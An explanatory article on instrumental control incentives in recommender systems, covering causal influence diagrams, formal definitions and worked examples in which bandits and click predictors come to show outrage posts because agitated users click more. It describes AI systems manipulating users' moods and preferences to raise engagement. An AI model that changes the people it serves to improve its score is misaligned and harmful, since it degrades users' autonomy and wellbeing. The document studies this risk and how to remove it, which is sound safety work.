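# Instrumental control incentives in recommender systems: how maximising engagement can reward changing the user

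## How recommenders learn from what people click

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person from a collection too large to look through, such as social media posts, films, holiday flats or accounts to follow. Most recommenders learn from engagement, which here means recorded user behaviour that serves as the training signal, such as clicks, likes, watch time or return visits. Because recommendations can also affect the people whose behaviour is recorded, a recommender can reach a higher score either by finding items that suit people as they are or by changing people so that they engage more with the items on offer. AI safety researchers call the incentive to change people an instrumental control incentive (roughly, a reward for affecting something that lies between the system's choice and its score), and they disagree about how far real systems follow it.

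### From candidate to click

The code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025 builds the For You timeline in four stages, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). The service first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. Machine-learning models then rank the posts by estimating how the user would respond to each one. Filters, some applied before this ranking and some after it, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The last stage mixes in advertisements and other modules. X published newer code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), so the details may have changed. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same sequence for large platforms in general, where the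 initial pool can contain billions of items and the first selection has to be quick and rough.

Ranking decides what the person actually sees. In the traditional design a model predicts the probability of each kind of response, and the system adds these up with fixed weights:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

The model learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company set the weights, which can be lopsided. Bekavac and Mayer cite S. Messing's analysis of X's 2023 release, which reported that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If the score used only these two actions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply would score 0.127. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply would score 0.185 and rank higher, although it is half as likely to be liked.

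The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a practical reason for using engagement as a stand-in for the revenue and contented customers that companies presumably care about. Nobody has a good way to measure what one post, shown at one moment, contributes to those larger goals, but every post in a feed yields an immediate record of whether the person responded. Engagement can be measured in different ways, so two systems that both "maximise engagement" may reward quite different behaviour. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, but clickbait thumbnails spread and the company switched to expected watch time. Moehring and colleagues distinguish impulsive signals, such as resharing a link without opening it, from deliberative ones, such as filling out a survey.

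The system logs whether a person clicks an item or scrolls past it, and the log becomes training data. *PAIR* (2026), which describes a system at LinkedIn for recommending people, treats a click as a positive example and a profile shown but not clicked as a negative one. Labels can also draw on later behaviour. For a vacation-rental site, *A Multi-Source Ensemble Approach to Candidate Generation* (2026) derives labels from what users do over a following period, for example seven days, from clicks through to completed bookings. Engineers then refit the model on the enlarged log. Disney+ does this often during the week, according to *DRanker* (2026), using several months of viewing history and hundreds of millions of samples.

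The log is biased because it records responses only to items that an earlier version of the system showed, a limitation that *PAIR* acknowledges in its own data. The log doesn't show how the person would have responded to a different feed, or how that feed would have changed them.

### Reward, policy and state

Researchers represent a sequence of recommendations as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choice. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) do this in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, using five components. The state is the information available to the system when it chooses, typically a summary of recent responses, such as clicks per topic over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is the item or bundle of items it recommends. The reward is a number computed from engagement, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The transition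 function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. A policy is a rule that assigns a recommendation to every state, and training searches for a policy with high expected reward.

The state a recommender records for a user is different from the user state, which is whatever in the user affects their response to content, including preferences, opinions, beliefs and mood. The system has at best indirect evidence of the user state. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, but Alice is more likely to open an article on federal politics.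 Some designs try to close this gap. For example, *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) models engagement with a state that includes an estimate of the user's internal mental condition. However, a system can affect the user state without any such estimate.

### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

Engineers can train a recommender in several ways, which differ in what the training procedure counts as success.

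In supervised click prediction, the model learns from a fixed set of logged examples to estimate the probability that a given person will click on a given item. The model is judged by how accurate its estimates are, and a separate rule puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. Training fits the model to responses that have already happened and does not compare different sequences of recommendations by their later results.

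A contextual bandit chooses an item to show based on a description of the person and the situation (the context). It observes the reward for that item alone, then adjusts its choices to earn more immediate reward next time. It learns nothing about items it never shows, so it must sometimes try uncertain ones, which is called exploration. Even this simple procedure can affect people. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that showing someone a new type of content may give them a new interest, as well as reveal whether they already had one.

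Reinforcement learning extends the reckoning beyond the immediate response. The quantity to maximise is the cumulative reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present recommendation and the later terms are the rewards that follow. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) singles out three features that set the method apart from supervised learning: it intervenes, it learns as it goes, and it works with delayed reward. Delayed reward is the essential one for present purposes, since engineers can also run reinforcement learning on stored logs. The attraction for platforms is plain enough. People consume items one after another, and, as *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022) observes, videos watched or money spent add up naturally into a total to maximise.

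Suppose item A has a 30% chance of a click and doesn't change the person who sees it. Item B has only a 10% chance, but anyone who sees it will afterwards click on 50% of what the system recommends instead of 30%. A contextual bandit that has learned these probabilities shows A, because it has the higher chance of an immediate click. Over three recommendations with no discounting, however, showing A each time brings 0.9 expected clicks, while starting with B brings 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1. If the sequence continues indefinitely, starting with B is better whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. The calculation is the same whether B is a documentary that gives the person a lasting interest or a post that makes them angry.

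### Three lengths of time

Discussions of "long-term" influence often run together three quantities that can vary independently.

Interaction length is the number of recommendations and responses in one continuous exchange with a user. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count towards the current choice. A system with a horizon of one step is myopic. A discount factor instead reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so that with γ = 0.9 a click ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. A third timescale is the period over which engineers retrain a system on data that its own recommendations have shaped. For example, a person might watch forty videos in an evening on an app whose model optimises only for the response to the next video, while the company retrains that model every few days on months of logs. The interaction length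 is forty, the horizon is one, and the retraining continues for as long as the product exists.

A single step can also be large. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) discuss an algorithm that recommends a series of posts. They represent the selection as a single decision that affects the user's opinion, which in turn affects the clicks. A myopic system of this kind optimises only one decision at a time, but the user can still change between that decision and the clicks. The seven-day label on the rental site has a similar effect because it brings a week of later behaviour into otherwise ordinary supervised prediction.

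Retraining also produces drift even when the system does not optimise over a long horizon. If a feed shows more of whatever people clicked on last month, their habits may shift, and a model retrained on the next month's clicks will reflect that shift. This is called auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learning system's input data caused by its own outputs. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) makes a related distinction between feedback that arises from a platform's scale, as popular posts reach more and more people, and the deliberate steering that a reinforcement learner could carry out over a longer horizon. Finding that a platform's users have changed over a year therefore does not show whether anything in the training rewarded the change.

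### Preference, opinion and mood

What has changed in the user also matters. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless inside a model that represents them all as a probability of clicking, but it causes problems when someone treats evidence about one as evidence about another.

Mood changes fastest, within minutes or hours. An irritated person may share and comment more for an evening and behave as usual the next day. An opinion is a judgement, for example that a mayor is corrupt, and it can last for years or change after one good article. Moehring and colleagues point out that people comment both on things they like and on things they dislike, so a count of comments is a poor measure of opinion. A preference concerns what the person chooses or values. A lasting change in preference should be visible in choices that persist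 from one session to the next, and the most convincing evidence is choices among options the recommender did not select. A jump in clicks within one session could reflect a change in any of the three, or in none of them, because the person may just have discovered that something exists.

### Russell's concern and the links it needs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, made the best-known statement of this concern in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that for a system designed to maximise click-through, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to present things the user likes to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.

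Predictability helps a recommender maximise clicks when it lets the recommender choose posts the user is more likely to click. It isn't enough by itself, since a person who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but never clicks. Suppose someone clicks on 30% of political posts and 30% of sports posts. No mix of the two can raise the click rate above 30%. If the same person came to click on 60% of political posts and no sports posts, the average over both topics would be unchanged, but the recommender could show only politics and get a click rate of 60%. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests that emotion could have a similar effect, because it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on.

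Within a few lines, Russell's passage moves from what would maximise clicks, to what algorithms have learned to do, to consequences that include the resurgence of fascism. These are separate claims (that an incentive exists, that a system has learned to act on it, that people are harmed), and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and accepts the principle for a sufficiently sophisticated system, but doubts that it describes current ones. The post argues that changing people is hard, so noise would swamp any gain in predictability, as would the much larger gain from matching content to the preferences people already have. There is certainly noise. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms,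 and a little over 5% on TikTok. The forum post also gives a counterexample, in which introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes them more likely to click on that channel later without changing what they want.

For a recommender to end up changing people because doing so brings engagement, four links have to hold.

1. Content changes the user. The recommendations must alter the user state, and the alteration must last long enough to affect a later response.
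2. The changed user engages more. Many changes would leave engagement where it was or reduce it, as when a person grows tired of a topic or of the whole app.
3. Training credits the system for this. The extra engagement must count in favour of the recommendation that brought about the change. Reinforcement learning can arrange this across many steps. In a myopic system, tomorrow's clicks do nothing for today's choice, unless the change and the response fall within the same step.
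4. The system learns to exploit it. The training process has to come across recommendations that have the effect, and to pick the effect out from everything else that makes people click or not click.

The 2020 paper on incentives says the incentive depends on two conditions, that content influences the user's opinion and that the influenced opinion affects the objective. Links 2 and 3 split the second condition, because a change in the user can raise actual engagement without being counted in training. The fourth link concerns whether the trained policy acts on the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases where a reinforcement-learning recommender changes a user's preferences as part of a policy for increasing long-term engagement. They distinguish tampering that is "learnable" from tampering that a trained policy "exploits". Tampering must be learnable before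 a policy can exploit it, but a system that could increase engagement by changing its users may still settle on a policy that never does so.

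## What an instrumental control incentive is

An incentive in this sense is a property of a task, so it exists whether or not anyone has trained a system on that task. Someone could work out how much the best possible policy gains by changing people if they knew how posts affect people, how people click and what the training procedure counts. Everitt and colleagues gave this idea a precise definition, which starts from a diagram of causes and effects and adds a numerical model to it. The definition then compares the system's expected score with the score in a situation that cannot actually occur.

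### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph in which each node is a variable and arrows run from causes to their direct effects, never forming a loop. Decision nodes represent what the system chooses, utility nodes represent the quantities it maximises, and structure nodes represent everything else. No arrows leave a utility node. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the system has access to that variable's value when it chooses.

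The content recommender in the 2021 paper has five nodes. The user's original opinions affect the system's model of those opinions, and the system consults this model when it chooses posts. The original opinions and the posts together determine the user's influenced opinions. Clicks are the utility, and they depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. Two routes therefore lead from the decision to the score:

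posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Suiting people as they are brings clicks by the direct route, and changing them brings clicks by the route through opinions.

The arrows have to stand for causes, because correlations can mislead. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who finds that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the chance of rain and a slippery pavement. If the farmer had turned it on deliberately, the pavement would still get wet, but the sprinkler's running would not be evidence about the season. Correlations in a click log can mislead in the same way. Suppose agitated people click more during an election campaign, but only because the campaign causes both the agitation and the clicking. Agitating someone in a quiet month might then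 produce no extra clicks.

### From the diagram to a model

A diagram shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from its direct causes and a random term. The random terms are independent of each other and represent everything the model leaves out. The decision node has no function until someone chooses a policy. The model then determines the probability of every outcome, and a policy is optimal if it maximises expected utility.

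In an invented example, a system shows a user one post, either a calm one or an outrage post. The calm post leaves the user calm, while the outrage post agitates them before they decide whether to click. A click is worth 1 and no click is worth 0. The click probabilities are as follows.

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Outrage post | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The post determines the user's mood, so only two of these four combinations can occur. The calm post makes the user calm and earns 0.30. The outrage post makes the user agitated and earns 0.50, so the optimal policy is to show the outrage post.

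These two numbers don't show why the outrage post wins. It might be more interesting, or it might win because it puts the user in a mood to click. To separate these explanations, we would need to show the outrage post to a user in the mood that the calm post would have produced, which never happens.

The tool for this is a nested counterfactual, one hypothetical placed inside another. X is the variable of interest, here mood, and d is a decision the system could have made, here showing the calm post. The calculation has three steps.

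1. Let the policy make its actual decision.
2. Work out the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. Call this value X(d).
3. Set X to X(d), leave the actual decision in place everywhere else, and work out the utility again. Call the result U(X(d)).

The random terms stay the same, so we are comparing outcomes for the same user on the same occasion. In the example, the outrage post stays but the user's mood becomes calm, and the click probability is 0.25. Everitt and colleagues use an example with political and apolitical posts, where the nested counterfactual is the number of clicks the posts actually shown would get if the user held the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced.

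### The definition

There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, in a decision context c, if for every optimal policy π

Eπ[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ Eπ[U | c]

The decision context is everything the system observes before it chooses. The right-hand side is the expected utility in that context under the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility when X instead takes the value that d would have given it, while the decision's other effects stay the same. If the two sides differ, the decision affects utility through X. Everitt and colleagues call the incentive instrumental because controlling X is a means of obtaining utility.

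The formula doesn't specify which alternative decision d to use. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) states the missing condition in an earlier version of the definition, which calls the same property a control incentive. For every optimal policy, the two sides must differ for some alternative decision in some context with positive probability. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) likewise requires only that such a d exists, so one alternative is enough.

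In the two-post example, the system observes nothing, so there is only one context, and the only optimal policy is to show the outrage post. If d is the calm post, the left-hand side is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.50, so there is an instrumental control incentive on mood.

Statisticians call this quantity a natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable. Replacing the calm post with the outrage post raises the click probability by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50. If the user's mood stayed calm, the replacement would lower the probability by 0.05, to 0.25. The change in mood adds 0.25. All of the outrage post's advantage therefore comes through mood, and if the system's score ignored that path, the calm post would score higher, at 0.30 against 0.25.

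The phrase "for every optimal policy" means that adding one post to the example can remove the incentive. If the third post were a documentary clip that users click with probability 0.50 whether they are calm or agitated, the system could reach the highest possible score in two ways. One of them doesn't depend on mood, so the incentive on mood would disappear, even though showing the outrage post would still be optimal. If the clip's click probability fell to 0.49, the incentive would return.

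The average also includes everyone in the same context. Alice and Bob, the two students with identical click histories, look the same to the recommender. Suppose agitation makes Alice more likely to click on the optimal post and Bob less likely by the same amount. If users like Alice and users like Bob are equally common, the differences cancel and there is no incentive in that context, even though mood affects what both of them click on.

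The formula uses "not equal", so the effect on X can lower the system's score as well as raise it. Suppose the outrage post would score 0.60 with a calm user and still scores 0.50 with an agitated one. The system shows the post, which agitates the user, and scores 0.10 less than it would if the user stayed calm. Under the definition, the system still has an instrumental control incentive on mood, because the decision's effect on mood changes the score.

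### Finding the incentive from the diagram alone

Click probabilities are often unknown, while the arrows may be easier to establish. Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for this situation. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node:

decision → … → X → … → utility

"Admits" means that at least one numerical model with those arrows has the incentive in some decision context.

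The first half of the theorem is that the criterion is sound, which means that no model of the diagram can have the incentive without such a path. The path can be missing in only two ways. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the system decides, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. If no path runs from X to any utility node, the replacement may change X but not the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal for every setting of the random terms, so they are also equal on average. The argument holds for every policy, optimal or not.

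The criterion is also complete, which means that whenever the path exists, some model of the diagram has the incentive. The proof constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If X is instead given the value it would have had under decision 0, everything after X on the path copies that 0 and the utility falls from 1 to 0. No test that uses only the arrows can therefore be sharper, because any test that cleared a variable on such a path would be wrong about the copying model.

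In the recommender diagram, only clicks and influenced opinions lie on such a path. The designers wanted the system to have an incentive to control clicks, but this also gives it an incentive to control opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. The theorem doesn't distinguish wanted incentives from unwanted ones, so the designers have to judge which are which. Everitt and colleagues show that rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences can remove the path through influenced opinions.

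The original opinions don't lie on such a path, since no post can change what the user thought beforehand, but they can still inform the system's decision. Everitt and colleagues say there is a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. The recommender diagram allows a response incentive on original opinions, which reach the decision through the system's model of them, and a control incentive on influenced opinions. The same system can therefore have an incentive to suit people as they are and an incentive to change them.

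### Value of control

An older concept in decision analysis, value of control, measures whether a decision-maker would benefit from being able to set a variable at will. X has positive value of control if

highest expected utility as things are < highest expected utility if the system could also choose how X is determined

A variable X can have positive value of control even if the system has no means of affecting it. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it had no way to do so. In the recommender diagram, every node except the decision admits positive value of control. This includes the users' original opinions, because a recommender might well score higher if it could choose what its users believed before they arrived.

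Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control, restricted to variables that the decision can influence. This is accurate for diagrams, where any variable that lies between the decision and a utility node satisfies the graphical tests for both. In a particular numerical model, though, a variable can also have an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. In the two-post example, the system already obtains 0.50, the highest number in the table. Free control over the user's mood would add nothing, so mood has zero value of control despite the incentive. If the calm post earned 0.60 from an agitated user, value of control would be positive, because the system would gain from a combination that its posts can't produce.

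Value of control is therefore about what more the system could gain with extra powers, whereas the instrumental control incentive is about how its existing decision affects the score through X.

### Side effects

A system can also change a user without gaining anything from the change. Suppose users click on the outrage post with probability 0.50 and the calm post with probability 0.30, whatever their mood. The system still shows the outrage post, which agitates the user, but the click probability would have been 0.50 even if the user had stayed calm. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on mood, and the agitation is a side effect of choosing the post that users are more likely to click.

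Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from the definition. Every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way, but if no path leads from that variable to utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) shows an example in a diagram where the state of concern doesn't influence the reward, so there is no incentive to control it.

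The difference matters when a designer tries to fix the system. Suppose the designer stops rewarding the effect of mood on clicks. This changes the system's best choice if the outrage post gets clicks by changing the user's mood, but the post stays on top if the agitation is only a side effect. Before the fix, the user's experience and the system's behaviour are the same in both cases.

### Intention

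*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* introduces the concept as a formal version of what an agent "wants" to influence. "Wants" is not meant literally, because the definition refers only to decisions, variables and expected utility. A task can create an incentive to influence a user's mood even if the ranking model has no representation of mood. A system that does have an estimate of mood might still show the outrage post for some other reason.

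Several researchers have tried to define intention with the same mathematical tools. *The Reasons that Agents Act* reproduces one test from earlier work. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if it would become willing to switch to another policy once its effect on the variable was guaranteed anyway. For example, someone who drives to the shop only to get milk would be willing to stay at home if the milk were certain to arrive.

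This test can disagree with the definition of an incentive. Suppose the user in the two-post example will be agitated whatever the system does. The outrage post then earns 0.50 and the calm post 0.20, so the system still loses clicks by switching to the calm post. Applied to mood alone, the test therefore shows no intention to influence mood, although there is an instrumental control incentive on it. If the calm post's 0.20 were 0.50 instead, the two posts would do equally well and the test would be met. The incentive would be unchanged, because its calculation doesn't use that number. The results can differ because the incentive is calculated by changing the mood while keeping the outrage post, whereas the test changes the post while keeping the mood.

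The result of the intention test may seem odd, since agitation is what makes the outrage post worth showing. The definition allows other variables to be guaranteed alongside mood, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes its own account of intentional causation after finding problems with a related definition. We can use the concept of an incentive without settling this question, but a proof that an incentive exists is not evidence of intent.

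Everitt and colleagues also mention that an earlier account of intention, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, picks out only variables that determine what the optimal policy does, whereas an instrumental control incentive can exist on a variable that doesn't affect that choice. If the outrage post earned 0.35 from a calm user instead of 0.25, there would still be an incentive on mood, since 0.35 differs from 0.50. But the outrage post would beat the calm post's 0.30 even with the path through mood cut.

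### Incentives for reward influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the person rather than from the path to the score. In its model, a person has a cognitive state at each step, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. This corresponds closely to the user state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule that assigns a value to every event, so when the person changes, the reward function changes too. Three definitions follow.

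- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequence of cognitive states a person would go through if the system followed an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step.
- A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution over these sequences.
- An objective creates incentives for reward influence if every policy that is optimal for the objective influences the reward.

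The definition of a policy's influence formalises the general idea of changing a user's state from how it would have developed without the system. It covers both good and bad influence. Carroll and colleagues also define an incentive towards a particular cognitive state, which exists when that state is the most likely one at a given time under any optimal policy but not under inaction. An instrumental control incentive does not have to favour a particular state.

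Carroll and colleagues describe their notion, incentives for reward influence, as broader than earlier ones because it includes side effects. They give the example of an objective that rewards a policy only for being random, so the best policy acts entirely at random. If random actions change people, every optimal policy changes them, and the objective creates incentives for reward influence. There is no instrumental control incentive, because the change in people doesn't affect the score. Similarly, if the outrage post scores highest whatever the user's mood, and the user would have stayed calm without the system, there is an incentive for reward influence but no instrumental control incentive on mood.

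Some designs try to remove a system's incentive to change people, on the assumption that accidental effects are less harmful than effects the training rewards. Carroll and colleagues chose a broader scope because they doubt that this assumption holds in many real settings. They cite a simulated recommender from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* as a case where it fails.

An instrumental control incentive can also exist without an incentive for reward influence, so "broader" is not quite the right word. Suppose the click probability for the outrage post with an agitated user were 0.10 instead of the 0.50 in the original table, as might happen if angry people closed the app. The calm post would then be optimal at 0.30. It would score only 0.20 if the user were agitated, so the system's score depends on its effect on mood, and there is an instrumental control incentive. But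 a user who would have been calm without the system is also calm with it, so the optimal policy has no influence by the definition of Carroll and colleagues.

This disagreement arises because the two concepts use different baselines. An instrumental control incentive is defined by comparison with any other decision the system could have made, whereas reward influence is defined by comparison with inaction, and a recommender that must fill a screen has no obvious way of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues face this difficulty in an example where the system can show either news or clickbait. They treat showing news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would do so by default, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. A different default could change whether the system counts as influencing anyone.

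### What the definition leaves open

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The recommender diagram admits an incentive on influenced opinions, but it also fits models where there is none, either because opinions don't affect which posts people click, because the posts are too dull to change any opinion, or because an equally good post is available whatever the user thinks. The theorem is therefore most informative when there is no path, since then there is no incentive, whatever numbers the model uses.

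The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A change of opinion that moved the click rate from 10% to 10.001% would satisfy the definition as well as one that doubled it. The size of the effect may matter more than its existence to an engineer comparing two designs or a regulator deciding what to investigate. Calculating that size requires numbers for how much a post changes the user's opinion and how much that change affects clicks.

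The definition also covers only a single decision. Everitt and colleagues consider this adequate for supervised learning, contextual bandits and the choice of a policy for a Markov decision process, where the whole policy counts as one decision. They add that causal diagrams struggle to express causal relationships that change over time. The definition refers only to optimal policies. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect prediction of behaviour, which assumes that a system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A system may therefore fail to exploit a gain that it could learn to exploit.

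The hardest requirement to meet is knowing the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues observe that it often follows from design choices. This is true of part of a recommender, since engineers know what information the model receives and how they compute the reward. But the arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks represent users' psychology, which the design doesn't specify. Kaddour and colleagues warn that causal assumptions often can't be tested with the data at hand, and that some can't be tested with any data.

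In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams for the same situation, one with an arrow from X to utility and one without. Both can give the same probabilities for every policy, but only the diagram with the arrow shows the incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues similarly report in the later *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

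The two-post example has this problem. If a platform ran a perfect experiment, assigning each post at random to a million users and recording their moods and clicks, it would find that the calm post leaves people calm and earns 0.30, while the outrage post agitates them and earns 0.50. It would see the same figures if mood had no effect on clicks and the agitation were a side effect. To tell the two cases apart, it would need the 0.25 figure for calm users looking at the outrage post, but the experiment contains no such users.

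Real people vary more than this, and some would stay calm after seeing the outrage post. Comparing them with the agitated users would help only if the two groups were otherwise alike, but people who stay calm may care less about the topic. To find the missing number, an experimenter would have to change users' moods by some means other than the post, such as having some of them do something relaxing just before they decide whether to click.

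## Influence within a single interaction

The length of the horizon matters, but a single decision is enough to create the incentive if the content changes the user before the system records the feedback. In the two-post example, the system makes one choice and the user gives one response. The system doesn't look ahead, yet its best choice is to agitate the user. Discussions of the problem often blame reinforcement learning. Carey and colleagues quote Stuart Russell as saying that "reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to maximize the reward", where the state of the world is the user's brain.

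### The order of events

We can see the role of timing if we keep every click probability in the example but have the outrage post agitate the user only after they decide whether to click. The user arrives calm, sees one post and is still calm when deciding. A calm user clicks the calm post with probability 0.30 and the outrage post with probability 0.25, so showing the calm post maximises expected clicks.

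The incentive on mood also disappears. The diagram now needs two mood variables, one for the mood on arrival and one for the mood afterwards:

post → click

mood on arrival → click

post → mood afterwards

The post can't affect the user's mood on arrival, and the user's mood afterwards can't affect the click, so no path runs from the post through either mood to the click. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues therefore implies that there is no instrumental control incentive on either mood, whatever the click probabilities. The outrage post would still agitate anyone who saw it, but the agitation wouldn't make a click more likely.

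Some people react faster than others. Suppose a share q of users become agitated before they decide whether to click, and the rest only afterwards. The outrage post then earns

0.50q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.25q

This is more than 0.30 when q is above 0.2, so the outrage post is the better choice if more than one user in five reacts in time. The formal incentive on mood exists whenever q is above zero. Even when the calm post is the best choice, it would get slightly less engagement if the fast-reacting users had the mood that the outrage post gives them.

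A system can also benefit from a mood it didn't cause. If the user arrives agitated, the outrage post earns 0.50 and the calm post 0.20. A system that can detect the agitation will show the outrage post, even if no post can change the user's mood before the click.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which this has worse consequences. A system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob values being shown them at −100 in his original state and at 100 once he believes them. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. When Bob evaluates each action from his state at the time, a myopic system doesn't show him the theories as long as he dislikes them. But if he already believes them, it keeps showing them to him, so he stays in a state that the system had no incentive to bring about.

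With everything else unchanged, the result is different if Bob gives his evaluation after the first exposure has converted him. He then values that exposure at 100 instead of −100, so a system with a horizon of one step does best by converting him.

### How a bandit learns to agitate people

A very simple bandit can learn to show the outrage post. It keeps an average number of clicks for each post, and after showing a post for the nth time it updates that post's average:

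new average = old average + (click − old average) / n

Here "click" is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The bandit usually shows the post with the higher average and occasionally picks one at random. It has no variable for mood, no model of how posts affect people and no estimate of what happens after the click.

In the original example, where the mood changes before the click, the average for the outrage post approaches 0.50 and the average for the calm post approaches 0.30, so the bandit ends up choosing the outrage post. That post agitates users before they decide whether to click, so its average includes the clicks that come from agitation. The bandit chooses it using only the 0.20 difference between the averages, without any data on the mood change that causes the difference.

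A supervised click predictor can have the same effect. If its training log contains enough examples of both posts, it will predict a click probability of 0.50 for the outrage post, and sorting posts by predicted clicks will put that post on top. The predictor's training rewards only accuracy, but an accurate prediction includes the post's effect on the user.

Influence of this kind is fairly easy to learn because the feedback arrives at once. About 50 showings of each post are typically enough to separate click rates of 30% and 50% by two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Rates of 0.3% and 0.5%, which are closer to those in real feeds, would require about 8,000 showings of each post, which is still few for a large platform.

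But a system can have this incentive and never learn to act on it. For example, a bandit might try each post once and from then on always show the one with the higher average. If the calm post gets a click on its first showing and the outrage post doesn't, the bandit will show the calm post forever. This happens with probability 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%.

### What counts as one step

Designers choose what to treat as one step, and a user can change a great deal within it.

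A click on a headline comes before the user has read the article, so only the headline and picture can have affected the reader by then. Comments, shares and watch time come later. Suppose the outrage post agitates people only after they click, but the system now scores comments as well, with a click worth 1 and a comment worth 10. Among those who click, 2% of calm readers and 10% of agitated readers leave a comment. The expected scores are

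calm post: 0.30 × (1 + 10 × 0.02) = 0.36

outrage post: 0.25 × (1 + 10 × 0.10) = 0.50

If readers of the outrage post stayed calm, it would score only 0.30. Counting comments therefore brings back the incentive to influence the user's mood and makes the outrage post the best choice, even though the system still chooses one post for one user.

A whole page can also count as one step. In Everitt and colleagues' recommender diagram, the decision is a series of posts, and Carey and colleagues count the clicks over a period of time. Suppose a user arrives calm and reads a page of two posts in order. Each post affects the user's mood only after the user decides whether to click on it, and the system scores the page by its total clicks.

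| First post | Second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Calm | Outrage | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Outrage | Calm | 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 |
| Outrage | Outrage | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 |

Two outrage posts are the best choice, even though neither can affect its own clicks, because the first agitates the user, who is then more likely to click on the second. Everitt and colleagues warn of a related effect, in which a model's click predictions reflect changes of opinion caused by reading earlier posts.

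Scoring each post separately doesn't always solve this. Suppose a bandit starts by filling both places at random and averages the clicks for each kind of post across the two places. Outrage posts average 0.3125 clicks and calm posts 0.275, because both kinds sometimes follow an outrage post, which raises clicks on outrage posts and lowers clicks on calm ones. The bandit therefore moves towards showing only outrage posts. If it had started with calm pages and rarely tried an outrage post, the averages would have been about 0.25 for outrage and 0.30 for calm, so it would have kept showing calm posts. This is auto-induced distributional shift within a single page, because the bandit's choices determine the moods in which people see its posts.

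Carroll and colleagues discuss systems that treat each recommendation as a separate choice but score it by the watch time of the whole session, as they say YouTube did in 2016. A video that leaves people wanting to watch more therefore gets credit for the videos that follow, even though the system looks myopic because it just picks the video with the highest predicted session watch time. That prediction also depends on what the system will recommend later in the session.

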